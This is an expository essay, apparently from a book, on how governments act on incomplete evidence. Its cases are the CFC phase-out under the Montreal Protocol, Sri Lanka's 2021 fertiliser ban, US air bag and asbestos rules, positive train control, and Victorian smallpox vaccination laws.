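The evidence against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was much less complete when governments first acted. These gases were used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and they seemed ideal because they did not burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability would let CFCs drift up intact to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

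The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss from them. Cheap alternatives were available for sprays. Congress and the regulators did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, which had no cheap alternative. The gases and the evidence were the same in both cases, so this is one of the clearest historical examples of a government needing less evidence to act when a substitute is ready.

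In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning drastically every spring. No model had predicted such a hole, and scientists argued over whether chlorine, changing winds or the solar cycle had caused it. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had an answer. That same day a NASA aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and recorded a steep drop in ozone where chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose sharply. The measurements gave scientists strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

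The chemistry is now well established. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter. Clouds form in that air, and chlorine and bromine from man-made gases interact with the cloud particles, which lets them destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, changed its position in two steps. In 1986 it dropped its opposition to international limits. It had promising substitutes, but it expected to need about five years to bring them to market, and customers would not pay more for them unless regulation forced the change. *What does it take to ban a thing?* therefore overstates the case when it quotes an account that attributes the shift to DuPont having successfully developed alternatives. Early in March 1988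 the company's chairman was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern mid-latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The prospect of substitutes seems to explain the first change better, and the new evidence the second. It also helped that CFCs made up only about 3 per cent of the company's sales.

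### A schedule that governments could tighten

In 1987 the Protocol limited CFCs rather than banning them. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries got ten more years. The treaty weighted each gas by how much ozone it destroyed and limited the total, so a country could cut CFCs in sprays and foams first and keep using them in refrigerators until substitutes were available. Governments could therefore agree to halve their consumption without knowing how they would eliminate the rest.

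The parties also had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990. They could tighten the schedule for any gas already on the list by a vote that bound every member, without sending a new treaty to each parliament. They used this power in 1990 to set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC use in industrial countries, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. By then the evidence was stronger and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

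After the end date, a country could still ask the other parties for an essential-use exemption. It had to show that the gas was needed for health, safety or the functioning of society, and that no alternative was technically and economically feasible. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. A manufacturer could not get an exemption just because switching was expensive.

CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the benefit has been slow to arrive. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.)

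The fall in the chemicals is better evidence of whether the treaty is working than the size of the hole in any one year, which varies with the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst that year, the missing ozone weighed 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA's scientists attribute to an unusually powerful polar vortex. It averaged about 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

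The full 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if policies stayed in place. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Those dates may slip. The Protocol's limits do not cover feedstocks, the gases that factories convert into other products, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, according to new research, feedstock emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. As with phosphorus fireworks, a use that the drafters left out continues to cause damage.

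### When the substitute caused another problem

Many manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine and do not cause ozone depletion, the main concern in 1987, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and refrigerators, warms the climate about as much as 1,400 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

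Even so, the Protocol slowed warming as well as saving ozone, because the main CFC that HFC-134a replaced warms the climate roughly seven times as much per kilogram. But the world kept using more refrigerators and air conditioners, and with them more HFCs. Some of this HFC use was avoidable. In 1992 engineers working with Greenpeace took only a few months to build a prototype refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, which do no harm to ozone and add very little to warming. More than a billion such refrigerators are now in use, according to *What does it take to ban a thing?* However, hydrocarbons are flammable, which made them harder to use in large systems.

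HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so the parties could not control them by a simple vote. They needed an amendment, which each country had to ratify, and agreed on one in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The Kigali Amendment reduces HFCs in steps over several decades instead of banning them outright. WMO counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The International Ozone Commission estimates 0.3 to 0.5°C.

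That correction came 29 years after the original treaty. Acting on HFCs would probably have taken even longer if governments had not already had regular meetings, scientific panels and a fund to help poorer countries pay.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In May 2021 his government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides with almost no notice. Nearly all the country's rice farmers relied on synthetic fertiliser.

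The government's main health argument concerned a chronic kidney disease common among farmers in the dry north-central region. The disease was often fatal, and after more than two decades of research nobody had established its cause. Scientists suspected heat and dehydration, fluoride and hard water from wells, pesticides, and heavy metals such as cadmium. Phosphate fertiliser can contain cadmium, so the theory that fertiliser was involved had some basis. But urea, the main source of nitrogen for rice, contains practically none. Even if cadmium had been the cause, limiting it in phosphate fertiliser would have dealt with the problem far more cheaply than a blanket ban.

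Money was probably at least as important. The country was running out of foreign currency, and Rajapaksa put the cost of fertiliser imports at about $400 million a year.

Sri Lanka had nowhere near enough organic fertiliser to replace the synthetic kind. Urea is 46 per cent nitrogen, while compost is usually 1 to 2 per cent. To put 100 kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare of rice, a farmer needs about 217 kilograms of urea or 5 to 10 tonnes of compost. Farmers plant roughly 750,000 hectares of rice in the main season, so they would have needed something like 4 to 7 million tonnes of compost for that crop alone, and the lorries to carry it. Compost also releases its nitrogen slowly, and much of the nitrogen would have come too late for the first harvest.

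The government tried to import organic fertiliser instead. It refused a Chinese shipment of about 20,000 tonnes after its plant quarantine service reported finding harmful bacteria, and later paid the supplier $6.7 million to settle the dispute. Even without the bacteria, the shipment would have met well under 1 per cent of the need if it was no richer in nutrients than good compost.

In October the government began making exceptions, starting with tea, a major export. It lifted the ban in late November, less than seven months after imposing it. But farmers had already begun planting the main rice crop, world fertiliser prices had more than doubled since the spring, and importers were short of dollars. According to official statistics, the main-season rice harvest fell from about 3.1 million tonnes to 1.9 million. Tea production fell from about 300 million kilograms in 2021 to 250 million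 in 2022.

Fuel shortages and a collapsing currency also hurt farmers in 2022, so the ban does not account for all the losses, particularly of tea. The rice harvest is better evidence of the ban's effect because farmers gathered most of it in the first months of the year, before the worst of the economic crisis. In January 2022 the government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation, half of what it said a year's fertiliser imports cost. Rajapaksa admitted in April that withholding fertiliser had been a mistake.

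### Supply, price, time and a way to adjust

Sri Lanka's worst problem was the supply of compost. American match makers, by contrast, could produce the safe match on much the same equipment, and the Montreal negotiators asked only for cuts that countries could begin making in spray cans and foam. Before the ban, a Sri Lankan official could have tested the plan by asking where four million tonnes of compost would come from by October.

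The new refrigerants cost several times as much as CFCs, but few buyers noticed because a household refrigerator needs only a few hundred grams. Sri Lankan farmers could not solve their problem by paying more, because the fertiliser was not available. A substitute's higher price is a reason to move slowly, but a shortage of a substitute needed to grow food is a reason not to ban the old technology yet.

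More time would have helped Sri Lanka only if someone had used it to build up supply. Rajapaksa's original ten years might have been enough for farmers to try compost on part of their land, learn which crops suffered and keep using urea on those. DuPont used its years to build factories because it knew from the Protocol's dates that customers would have to buy the substitutes.

Officials need to be able to detect a mistake and undo it before most of the damage is done. The ozone treaty's early steps were small enough to allow this. Sri Lanka applied its ban to every farm at once, so the first clear evidence that it had failed came from the national harvest. The government corrected its mistake far faster than the Montreal parties dealt with HFCs, but lifting the ban could not restore rice crops that had already lacked nitrogen at a critical time.

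The policy would have failed even if research had proved that fertiliser caused the kidney disease, because Sri Lanka would still have had too little compost and too little rice. With that proof, the government would have had good reason to start in the north-central districts, bring in clean drinking water and low-cadmium fertiliser, and compare both the harvests and the number of new patients with those elsewhere. It could have started the same trial in 2021 on the weak evidence it had, because a mistake confined to a few districts would have done limited harm.

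## Acting on forecasts: air bags, asbestos and train control

Congress had a national count of the dead and injured when it required automatic couplers in 1893. A regulator who wants a new safety device in every car usually has much less evidence, because few cars have the device yet. She must use crash records, laboratory tests and perhaps data from some early buyers to forecast how many lives the device will save once everyone has it. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies to show that the benefits of any major rule would outweigh its costs. Later presidents kept the requirement in a softer form.

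### Putting a price on a forecast

To compare lives with dollars, regulators use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value would be $10 million. Economists estimate the actual value mainly by measuring how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $5.8 million in 2008 and $13.7 million for 2024. One weakness of this method is that workers may not know their risks. Another is that poorer people accept danger for less money, which is one reason agencies apply a single average to everyone.

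Regulators also calculate the cost per life saved, which is the cost of the rule divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. If that is lower than the value of a statistical life, the rule passes.

Suppose a sensor costs $100 and goes into 10 million new cars, for a total of $1 billion. Engineers expect it to prevent 150 deaths over the life of those cars. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $1.5 billion. Each life saved costs $6.7 million, so a rule requiring the sensor passes a cost-benefit test. But if half of all drivers find the sensor annoying and switch it off, it prevents only 75 deaths. The benefit falls to $750 million and each life saved costs $13.3 million, so the rule fails even though the sensor works as well as before. The rule breaks even at 100 deaths prevented, so the regulator must expect at least two-thirds of drivers to leave the sensor on.

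Other assumptions can also make the rule fail. If everyone leaves the sensor on but its malfunctions kill 60 people, it saves a net 90 lives, which isn't enough. The regulator may also discount future lives as she would money, counting a death prevented later as worth less than one prevented today. If the 150 deaths would have happened eight years from now on average, the rule passes at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which counts them as 118, but fails at 7 per cent, which counts them as 87.

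### The interlock and the detachable belt

The US government required seat belts in all new cars from the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring *passive restraints*, which protect occupants without any action on their part. One kind was an automatic belt, fixed to the door, that wrapped around the occupant as the door closed. The other was the air bag, which inflates when a sensor detects a sudden deceleration. According to the Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), regulators imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrew it, imposed it again and withdrew it again over the course of about 60 official notices.

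A 1972 rule required passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars made after August 1975. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. The seat sensors could mistake a bag of groceries or a dog for an unbelted passenger. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, or accepting either as a way to meet a standard. It also gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts. In 2012 Congress allowed carmakers to use interlocks to meet a standard, but regulators still may not require them.

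The repeal also weakened the rules for automatic belts, though the effect took years to show. Regulators had at first accepted only automatic belts that people could not detach. In April 1974, at a carmaker's suggestion, they agreed to allow an ordinary buckle if an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to refasten it. When Congress outlawed those devices, the regulators dropped the condition but still allowed the buckle.

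In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He proposed trying them first in up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, decided within months that the trial was unnecessary and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, forecast that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but by 1980 it had lowered its estimate to 9,000.

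The 1977 forecast assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have air bags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars instead, and most of those belts could be unbuckled. NHTSA, now under the Reagan administration, reasoned that many people would undo the belt once and leave it undone. Belt use had to rise by at least 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost of about $1 billion, and the agency said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5 points. It withdrew the rule that October.

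The evidence on belt use suggested otherwise, though not firmly. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with detachable automatic belts, and their occupants wore them 84 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA gave this little weight because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The objection about interlocks looks weak, because General Motors sold 13,000 Chevettes without one in 1980, and belt use was still 70 per cent with automatic belts and 31 per cent with manual ones. The objection about buyers is stronger, since people who choose a car with automatic belts probably mind belts less than most.

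### What State Farm requires of an agency

State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the withdrawal, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious answer was to require air bags, which the agency still considered effective, but its explanation did not discuss that option. Lawyers for the carmakers offered reasons against it, such as the difficulty of fitting air bags in small cars, but the justices would not consider reasons that the agency itself had not given.

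Under the ruling, whether an agency is making or repealing a rule, it must examine the relevant data, explain how the facts it found led to its choice, and consider an obvious alternative that its own rule already allows. An agency may repeal a rule because it doubts the benefits, but it cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to discuss the evidence it has and generally explain why it is acting before looking for more. The justices did not decide whether the forecast of lives saved was right, and NHTSA could have tried to repeal the rule again with a better explanation.

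The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia, because a driver has to remember a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. In surveys, most people who did not wear belts had forgotten them or found them a nuisance, and only 20 to 40 per cent of the public opposed wearing them. Justice William Rehnquist, for the minority, found NHTSA's explanation adequate and added that a newly elected administration may reasonably reappraise a programme's costs and benefits. His argument has merit, because such a forecast depends partly on a judgement about how people will behave, and two administrations can read the same surveys differently in good faith.

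The Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, issued a new rule in 1984. According to a Justice Department court filing, it required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat belt laws by April 1989, but too few did. Carmakers could choose automatic belts or air bags, but the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 required air bags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

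### Deaths from air bags

The early air bags could also kill. They burst out at up to 200 miles an hour, partly because NHTSA's crash test required them to protect an unbelted, average-sized man when his car hit a wall at 30 miles an hour. Anyone within a few inches of the cover took the full force. Babies in rear-facing seats were that close, as were short drivers and unbelted children who slid forward when the car braked. Some died in crashes that were otherwise too slow to injure them seriously.

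By the end of 1996, more than 20 million passenger air bags were on the road, and they had killed about thirty children. Coleman's trial of 500,000 cars might not have exposed the problem, because at that rate it would have produced perhaps one or two such deaths over several years, too few to stand out unless someone was looking for them. Laboratory tests with child-sized dummies could have shown the danger much sooner, and engineers had known since the 1970s that an inflating bag could injure a child who was too close.

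In 1997 NHTSA relaxed its test, and carmakers reduced the force of their air bags by roughly 20 to 35 per cent. Officials and safety groups told parents to put children in the back seat. From 1998 owners at special risk could get permission for an on-off switch. Congress ordered a redesign that year, and between 2003 and 2006 carmakers phased in bags that inflate more gently or not at all when a small person is in the seat. NHTSA now tests them with dummies the size of a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman.

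NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to inflating front air bags. Nearly 90 per cent of them happened in vehicles made before 1998. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 per cent of those passengers were children. The agency also estimates that front air bags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, or about 170 for every death it attributes to them. That death count excludes at least 28 Americans killed by defective Takata inflators that exploded and sprayed metal.

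The ratio looks excellent, but it combines people who gained with people who lost. Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 1997 that passenger air bags made children under ten in the front seat about a third more likely to die in a frontal crash. For several years, then, the mandate protected adults while endangering some children. Many parents would dispute that this was a clear gain, even though the mandate saved lives overall.

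The forecast was also much too high. Front air bags saved 2,790 people in 2017, less than a third of the 9,000 a year that NHTSA predicted for passive restraints in 1980. One reason is that belt use rose from about one driver in nine in 1980 to nine in ten in 2017, and belts prevent many of the deaths that bags would otherwise have prevented. The bags also proved less protective than officials had expected. A forecast this wrong can still lead to the right decision if the benefits exceed the costs by a wide enough margin, as they did here. At $10 million each, 2,790 lives are worth about $28 billion a year, while fitting bags to the 17 million vehicles sold in 2017 would have cost $8.5 billion even at $500 a vehicle.

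### The asbestos ban of 1989

EPA spent ten years preparing its case against asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre whose dust causes cancer and lung disease when inhaled. In July 1989 it ordered most asbestos products to be phased out in three stages by 1996, with another year allowed for selling old stock. It forecast that the ban would prevent 202 deaths over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per death prevented.

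The average hid enormous differences between products. These are EPA's own forecasts, as the appeals court quoted them:

| Product | Deaths prevented in 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

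Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths prevented, at a much lower cost per life saved. An economist would probably have banned asbestos in new brakes, carefully weighed a ban for gaskets, and still allowed it in pipe and shingles.

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban. The opinion, by Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, rested largely on the law's requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule. Smith ranked the options in the law by burden, with warning labels near the bottom and a total ban at the top. EPA had to start at the bottom, work out the costs and benefits of each option, and move to the next only if the risk was still too high. Instead, it had compared a ban with doing nothing more, and its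 five versions of a ban differed only in their dates. EPA's reason was that no level of exposure to asbestos was safe, but the court replied that Congress had not asked it to reduce the risk to zero.

The judges also objected that EPA had refused to weigh the dangers of the substitutes. An engineering study commissioned by EPA warned that asbestos-free brakes might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos ones. If they stopped those cars less well, road deaths could outnumber the cancers prevented. "A death is a death", Smith wrote, whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. It seems right to require regulators to weigh such dangers, and deaths caused by air bags soon showed why.

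Smith's argument about water pipe is less convincing. He compared the three lives that the pipe ban would save with EPA's estimate of up to 20 cancer deaths a year from factories making PVC, the plastic most likely to replace asbestos pipe. But that estimate covered all PVC plants. The ban would have added only the deaths from making somewhat more PVC, and nobody had calculated that number.

The court also criticized EPA's arithmetic on two points. EPA counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, then used the uncounted later ones to justify very high costs. A worker aged twenty would have remained at risk for more than thirty years after the counting stopped. EPA also discounted each death from the day the worker breathed the dust, and the court said it should have discounted from the day he fell ill. If a cancer appears thirty years after exposure, that change reduces a life saved to 0.41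 of a life at 3 per cent a year, and to 0.13 at 7 per cent. The court's method therefore gives slow diseases much less weight than sudden accidents that kill as many people.

The court let EPA keep its ban on new uses of asbestos and on products that manufacturers had already abandoned by July 1989. But EPA had the heavy burden of proving, product by product, that every milder measure would fail. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never tried to ban another chemical under the old law after 1991.

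### The asbestos ban of 2024

In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test and barred EPA from weighing cost when judging a risk. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still used in raw form. By then the country consumed less than a thousandth as much raw asbestos as at its peak in the early 1970s, according to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). Lawsuits, workplace limits and better substitutes had already achieved most of what the 1989 ban was meant to achieve. Asbestos brakes made up about 0.002 per cent of the replacement market, and the alternatives cost only about $5 more per brake.

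The main remaining users of asbestos were eight plants, owned by three companies, that made chlorine and caustic soda with asbestos filters. EPA expected converting them to cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, but the plants were old and the companies would have converted most of them eventually. The new equipment also uses less electricity. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, EPA estimated that the industry would spend between $1 million a year less and $7 million a year more than it would have spent without the rule. At 7 per cent, it estimated an extra cost of $34 million to $43 million a year.

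EPA estimated that preventing the cancers it could count was worth $6,000 a year at the lower discount rate and $3,000 at the higher one. If a life is valued at about $10 million, $6,000 a year equals one death prevented about every 1,700 years. The true benefit is larger, because EPA lacked the data to count some uses and did not put a value on asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The ban also saves electricity, and the resulting cleaner air could add millions of dollars a year in benefits. But counting only cancer, the 2024 ban cost far more relative to its benefit than the pipe ban that the court had called unreasonable in 1991.

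The new ban went before the same court. Chemical industry groups said it was too strict, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it was too weak. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reports that Olin, one of the few American companies that had used asbestos to make chlorine, withdrew its challenge weeks before the hearing in June 2026. A government lawyer told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that wanted a stricter rule.

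On 19 November 2026 the judges dismissed every challenge without ruling on that, because no challenger had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The ban therefore stands, with deadlines from six months to twelve years after it took effect. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under this law to survive a challenge in an appeals court. EPA had begun to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July.

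The chemical companies might have won if they had filed better paperwork, so we can learn little from the outcome about how strong EPA's evidence must now be. Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because they found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Engelhardt describes that rule as similar to the asbestos ban and declines to discuss what the decision means for later cases.

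### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Its driver had been texting. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, and President George W. Bush signed it on 16 October. The Act required *positive train control* by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The system compares a train's position and speed with what the signals and track allow, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

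Accident investigators had been asking for such a system for decades, but the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, had repeatedly told Congress that it would cost far more than it saved. In its 2010 analysis of the final rule, the agency estimated costs of $9.55 billion and benefits of $440 million over twenty years, using a 7 per cent discount rate. Costs were about 22 times the benefits at that rate and about 20 times at 3 per cent, so they exceeded the benefits at any plausible discount rate.

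Annualized over the twenty years, $9.55 billion is about $900 million a year. The regulator valued a life at $6 million, so the system would have had to prevent 150 deaths a year to pay for itself by saving lives alone. Investigators later listed about 150 accidents since 1969 that it could have prevented, which had killed roughly 300 people, or about six a year. Some supporters argued that the equipment would also let railways run trains closer together and save fuel. The railways denied this, and the regulator left those gains out of its main estimate.

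The work went slowly. Railways had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and ensure that one company's trains could run on another's tracks, a problem similar to the one railways had faced with couplers in the 1890s. In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018 and allowed further delays until the end of 2020. The railways finished in the last days of 2020, with the system running on all 57,536 miles of track the law covered. By the industry's own count, they had spent about $15 billion.

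Some people died in accidents before the train control system was in place. In May 2015, a train in Philadelphia took a curve at twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight passengers. A similar derailment in Washington State killed three in December 2017. The system would have prevented both. In February 2018, two crew members died in South Carolina when their train ran through a wrongly set switch while the signals were off so that workers could install the new equipment. These deaths fit the regulator's forecast of a small number each year. Such accidents are so rare that it may take decades to measure how many lives the system saves.

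One defence of Congress is that people care more about 25 deaths at once than about 25 separate ones, which the value of a statistical life ignores. For this to justify the cost of train control, each life lost in a train collision would have to count for about twenty times as much as one lost on the road. At $6 million a life, spending $9.55 billion on measures that only just passed a cost-benefit test would have saved about 1,600 people.

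### What courts, economists and legislatures ask for

Economists ask whether a rule's expected benefits exceed its costs, so they will accept a weak forecast if the likely gain is large enough. Courts ask mainly whether the agency followed its statute and gave reasons that its evidence supports. They can therefore leave a poor rule in place or strike down a good one that the agency explained badly, as they may have done with asbestos in new brakes. Reagan's order and its successors do not change what courts ask, because nobody can sue an agency for breaking them.

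A legislature needs neither a favourable forecast nor a reasoned explanation, as long as it stays within the Constitution. Congress required train control despite a forecast that the costs would be about twenty times the benefits, and no court could object that the benefits were too small. Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock because drivers disliked it, although regulators believed belts saved lives. It also required air bags before anyone had fixed the danger they posed to children.

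This freedom lets a legislature act on values that the arithmetic leaves out, but it also removes the duty to consider alternatives. Under the State Farm ruling, a regulator who proposed train control would probably have had to explain why the mandate should extend beyond lines with passenger trains, where a collision like the one at Chatsworth could happen again. Congress could require train control on freight lines as well without giving a reason.

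## Who resisted, who lobbied in favour, and what decided the outcome

Congress required train control in 2008 even though its forecast costs were about twenty times its benefits. In 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) dropped a rule meant to stop table saws from cutting off fingers, even though it had forecast net benefits of more than $1 billion a year. Forecasts alone don't decide the outcome. It also depends heavily on who expects to lose from a law and whether they can block it.

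### Where resistance comes from

Firms that must pay for a change are usually the first to object. Their best argument is that if the new product is more expensive, people will keep the old one longer or make do with something worse. This argument is serious if the price doubles, but not if it rises by 5 per cent, as it did for safe matches.

A patent holder's rivals may agree that the new device is safer and still oppose a law requiring it, because they would have to pay a competitor or leave the trade. Diamond's match patent raised this problem in 1910. A firm with a substitute to sell has reason to support the law, as DuPont did with CFCs and the makers of new asthma inhalers did later.

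Workers can object that they would lose wages or a hard-won skill while strangers benefited, and they often know best how a machine fails in daily use. Drivers' unions have often fought machines that threatened their members' jobs. American brakemen, however, petitioned for automatic couplers because they were the ones losing their hands.

Users may distrust a new technology because it endangers some of them even though it is safer on average, as early air bags endangered children. Other people object to compulsion itself, even if they think the device works, arguing that adults may take risks with their own bodies. That argument is much stronger against requiring safer saws than against requiring smallpox vaccination, because an unprotected saw mainly endangers its user, while smallpox spreads to other people.

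### Two ways to prevent smallpox

Before vaccination, doctors protected people from smallpox by *variolation*, which meant scratching matter from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin. The resulting illness was usually milder than naturally caught smallpox. In Boston in 1721, about 2 per cent of variolated people died, compared with 14 per cent of those who caught the disease naturally. But a variolated person could pass on full-strength smallpox, so a family that protected itself might start an outbreak among its neighbours.

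In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tried cowpox instead, a mild disease of cattle that also protects against smallpox. Vaccination with cowpox very rarely killed anyone and could not start a smallpox outbreak. But the protection wore off over the years. Parents' fears were also partly justified, because vaccinators often took fluid from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, which could spread other infections. *The Politics of Prevention* (Porter and Porter, 1988) describes a surgeon telling a parliamentary committee in 1871 about two sets of patients who had caught syphilis this way.

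The first Vaccination Act, passed in 1840 after a severe epidemic, outlawed variolation and offered vaccination free. But Parliament gave the work to the Poor Law guardians, the local boards that ran the hated workhouses. When the guardians of one south London parish insisted on vaccinating people in the workhouse, the vaccination rate fell by 96 per cent within a year, according to Indiana University Libraries' *United Kingdom*.

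An Act of 1853 required parents to have babies vaccinated within three months of birth, but gave nobody the job of enforcing it. In 1867 Parliament told the guardians to prosecute. Magistrates could fine parents up to twenty shillings, about five days' wages, and could repeat the fine until the parents complied. Those who did not pay could go to prison. From 1871 every local authority also had to appoint a vaccination officer.

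### Fines, leagues and an exemption

Repeated fines did far more harm to labourers than to rich parents. Opponents founded the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League in 1867, and more leagues and journals followed. Some of their leaders opposed vaccination for poor scientific reasons. Charles Creighton, a historian of epidemics, for example, believed that smallpox came from the vapours of decaying matter. The opponents' case against compulsion was better. Francis Newman, a retired professor of Latin, wrote that "Against the body of a healthy man Parliament has no right of assault", and he applied the same principle to healthy infants.

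John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, replied that a parent went to prison for disobeying the law, not for refusing vaccination, but he only assumed that the law was justified. A better answer is that an unvaccinated child could infect babies too young to be vaccinated and adults whose protection had worn off.

The opponents' main advantage was that local boards of guardians had to enforce the law. Guardians at Keighley, in Yorkshire, refused and went to prison. In Leicester, prosecutions rose from two in 1869 to more than a thousand in 1881. Tens of thousands of people marched through the town in March 1885, and the guardians there soon stopped prosecuting.

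A royal commission then spent seven years studying vaccination. Most of its members still favoured compulsion in 1896, but two years later Parliament exempted parents who could convince a magistrate that they had a conscientious objection. The historian Roy MacLeod credits the campaigners against compulsion with this change. Porter and Porter add that vaccination had by then made smallpox a less urgent problem, which made it easier for Parliament to give way.

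### Did compulsion or provision do the work?

Smallpox killed an average of 408 people per million a year in the twelve years of records before vaccination became compulsory, and 126 in the next forty-two. Noel Humphreys gave these figures to British statisticians, according to *The Hospital*'s report *Royal Statistical Society* (1897). The comparison makes compulsion look more effective than it was, because the records begin during an epidemic. *On the Influence of Vaccination in Diminishing the Mortality from Small-Pox* (1847) reports that deaths fell from 16,268 in 1838 to 2,715 in 1842.

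Official figures that start later and separate the age groups are more useful. These are yearly deaths per million people of each age in England and Wales:

| Period | Law on infant vaccination | All ages | Under 5 | 25 to 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847–53 | Free and voluntary | 305 | 1,617 | 66 |
| 1854–71 | Compulsory but weakly enforced | 223 | 817 | 131 |
| 1872–91 | Compulsory, with vaccination officers | 89 | 177 | 86 |

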